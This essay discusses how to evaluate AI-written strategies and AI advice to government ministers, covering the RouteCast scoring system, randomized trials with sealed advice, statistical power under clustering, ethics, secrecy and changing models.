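Like a forecast, a strategy can be checked against later events if its claims are specific enough. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) proposes RouteCast, a system that does this for strategies written by AI models. A model breaks each strategy into steps, each with a test of success and a condition for giving up. Fixed code then scores the strategy using only evidence from before the decision. The evaluator freezes the scores and later compares them with outcomes.

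The code values a strategy in stages, because a government can stop after an early failure. Suppose a pilot scheme costs 1 and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, a national reform costs another 4, has a 50% chance of success and is worth 30. The strategy's value is:

−1 + 0.5 × (−4 + 0.5 × 30) = 4.5

If the government had to pay for both stages at the start, the value would be only 2.5.

Manchuliantsau tried the scoring on 21 start-ups from 2012 to 2014, of which six had succeeded. RouteCast ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 76% of the time. With so few companies, the 95% interval is wide, from 47% to 98%, and includes the 50% expected by chance. An AI judge reached 68% without the companies' names and 76% with them, perhaps because it had memorized which companies had done well. Breaking the strategies into steps did not improve the ranking.

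These companies' fates were already public, so freezing the scores could prevent later adjustments but couldn't remove what the models had learned. The proposal would be more convincing with strategies for events that haven't happened yet. Even then, if a government freezes five strategies and carries out one, the later steps of the other four will never have a result. Manchuliantsau makes the related point that a system can rank strategies well without improving anyone's decisions. To measure that improvement, an evaluator has to compare decisions made with and without the system.

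### A trial that a government could run

A government could compare decisions made with and without AI advice as part of its ordinary work. Suppose a foreign minister has to decide whether to impose sanctions. Before seeing any AI advice, the minister writes down a first view, including the chance of success. Officials also write down how and when they will judge the result. A separate office gives the minister's briefing to an AI system and seals the answer. A coin toss then determines whether the minister may open it.

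Comparing the minister's first written view with their final one measures the advice's influence. If the minister starts at a 40% chance of success, the AI says 70% and the minister ends at 60%, the minister has moved two thirds of the way to the AI's estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) also collected first estimates before showing advice, in a forecasting game about running a city. When its 69 participants saw recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first estimate roughly a third of the weight. Writing down a view may make some ministers more stubborn, but it would do so whether or not they later open the envelope.

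Sealing the advice in every case, including those where the minister never sees it, makes the trial far more informative. The advice can change the choice of option only where it differs from the minister's first view, and evaluators can identify those cases from the sealed files. Suppose the advice differs in a quarter of decisions, and seeing it raises the success rate in those cases from 50% to 60%. Across all decisions, the rise is only 2.5 points, and detecting it would take about 6,260 decisions per group. If evaluators compare only the cases of disagreement, they need 385 of them per group, or about 1,540 decisions per group in total. This shortcut fails if advice that agrees with ministers also changes what they do, for example by making them stop looking for problems.

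Researchers can also use independent answers to test other ways of combining people and AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes asking a second person only when the first person and the AI system disagree. It could test the proposal on 1,055 old forecasts from a US government competition because the 111 forecasters had not seen any model's predictions. If they had, researchers could not have recovered their independent views.

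Officials who advise the minister shouldn't know whether the coin toss gave the minister access to AI until they have given their own advice. Liu and Sinchaisri show why with a model of an adviser who expects the client to consult a chatbot as well. Suppose an official thinks the right budget is $50 million and expects the chatbot to say $70 million. If the minister will simply average the two, the official should say $30 million to bring the average to $50 million. If the minister never asks the chatbot, that advice is $20 million too low. Officials who know the minister has access to AI can therefore change their own advice, and researchers could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the AI's advice.

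Some ministers randomly assigned to receive AI assistance won't use it, and some assigned to work without it will consult a chatbot on their own phones. The evaluator should still compare the groups as assigned, because ministers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. This comparison understates the effect of using AI. If 80% of the assisted group and 20% of the unassisted group use AI, an improvement of 10 points among users appears as a difference of 6 points between the groups, and the trial needs nearly three times as many decisions to detect it as it would if every minister followed the assignment.

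### Why 240 decisions count as 83

Suppose 12 ministries each log 20 decisions, and six of the ministries get access to the AI system. That makes 240 decisions, but those within a ministry resemble each other, just as one leader's decisions do. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. A value of 0.1 means that lasting differences between ministries account for 10% of the variation in results. The number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is:

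240 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1) = 240 / 2.9 ≈ 83

With about 41 in each group, the trial has only a 15% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. It would have the usual 80% chance only if the AI system raised the rate to about 78%, which is more than anyone should expect from advice. Waiting for more decisions would help little, because 12 ministries could never provide more information than 120 independent decisions (12 / 0.1), however many each ministry logged.

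Tossing the coin for each decision instead of each ministry avoids most of this loss, because every ministry then has decisions in both groups. The chance of detecting the same improvement rises to about 35%. But a minister who learns a useful question from the AI system may reuse it in a later decision for which the envelope stays sealed. That would improve decisions in both groups and hide part of the AI system's benefit.

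Evaluators could use the same 240 decisions to answer narrower questions much sooner. Suppose ministers normally abandon their first choice in 10% of decisions, and AI advice raises that to 30%. A trial that randomizes each decision separately would detect the change about 98% of the time, without waiting for any reform to succeed or fail. It could also show whether ministers request fewer reports after reading the advice, as Chen and colleagues' model predicts for some cases. If each log included ten forecasts with dates, evaluators could compare Brier scores too. None of these measures is the same as decision quality, but a government would have good reason to withdraw the system if it found ministers changing their minds more often and forecasting worse.

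### Ethics, secrecy and changing models

Critics could object to using a coin toss to decide whether leaders receive AI advice on a war. The trial would withhold good advice from half the cases if the AI system is good, and expose the other half to harm if it is bad. Doctors face the same objection and answer that a trial is justified while nobody knows which treatment is better. That answer fits AI advice reasonably well, especially as ministers already consult chatbots without any evaluation and would remain free to reject the advice. But people who live under sanctions, unlike patients in medical trials, have not agreed to take part.

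A government could start with decisions that are easier to reverse, such as grants and procurement, and exclude emergencies. This would make the trial safer and provide more cases, but it would not test AI assistance on the gravest decisions. An AI adviser that helps with procurement may not help in a nuclear crisis.

The need for secrecy is a more practical obstacle, because a file of ministers' private doubts would be valuable to foreign spies and to the opposition. The government can keep the files on a classified network and still let outsiders check later that nobody has altered them. Manchuliantsau's frozen scores have a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. A government could publish its own file's fingerprint on the day of the decision and release the file decades later. If the file contained only a yes or a no, an outsider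 could calculate the code for each answer and see which one matched, so officials would need to add random text first.

AI systems also change faster than trial results arrive. GPT-5.4 will be more than two years old when the acquisition trial gets its final scores, and few managers will still want to know whether it helped. One solution is to test a rule, such as giving ministers the best system available at the time, instead of a particular model. The trial would measure the rule's average effect as models change over several years, which is closer to what a government has to decide.

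The sealed files offer another partial solution. When a new model arrives, officials can give it the old briefings and see how often it recommends the same option as the old model. If the two agree in 95% of cases, the old results probably still apply, but if they agree in only 60%, the government would need a new trial. The new model's training data may include news of how the old decisions turned out, so its agreement is most informative on decisions that are recent or still secret.
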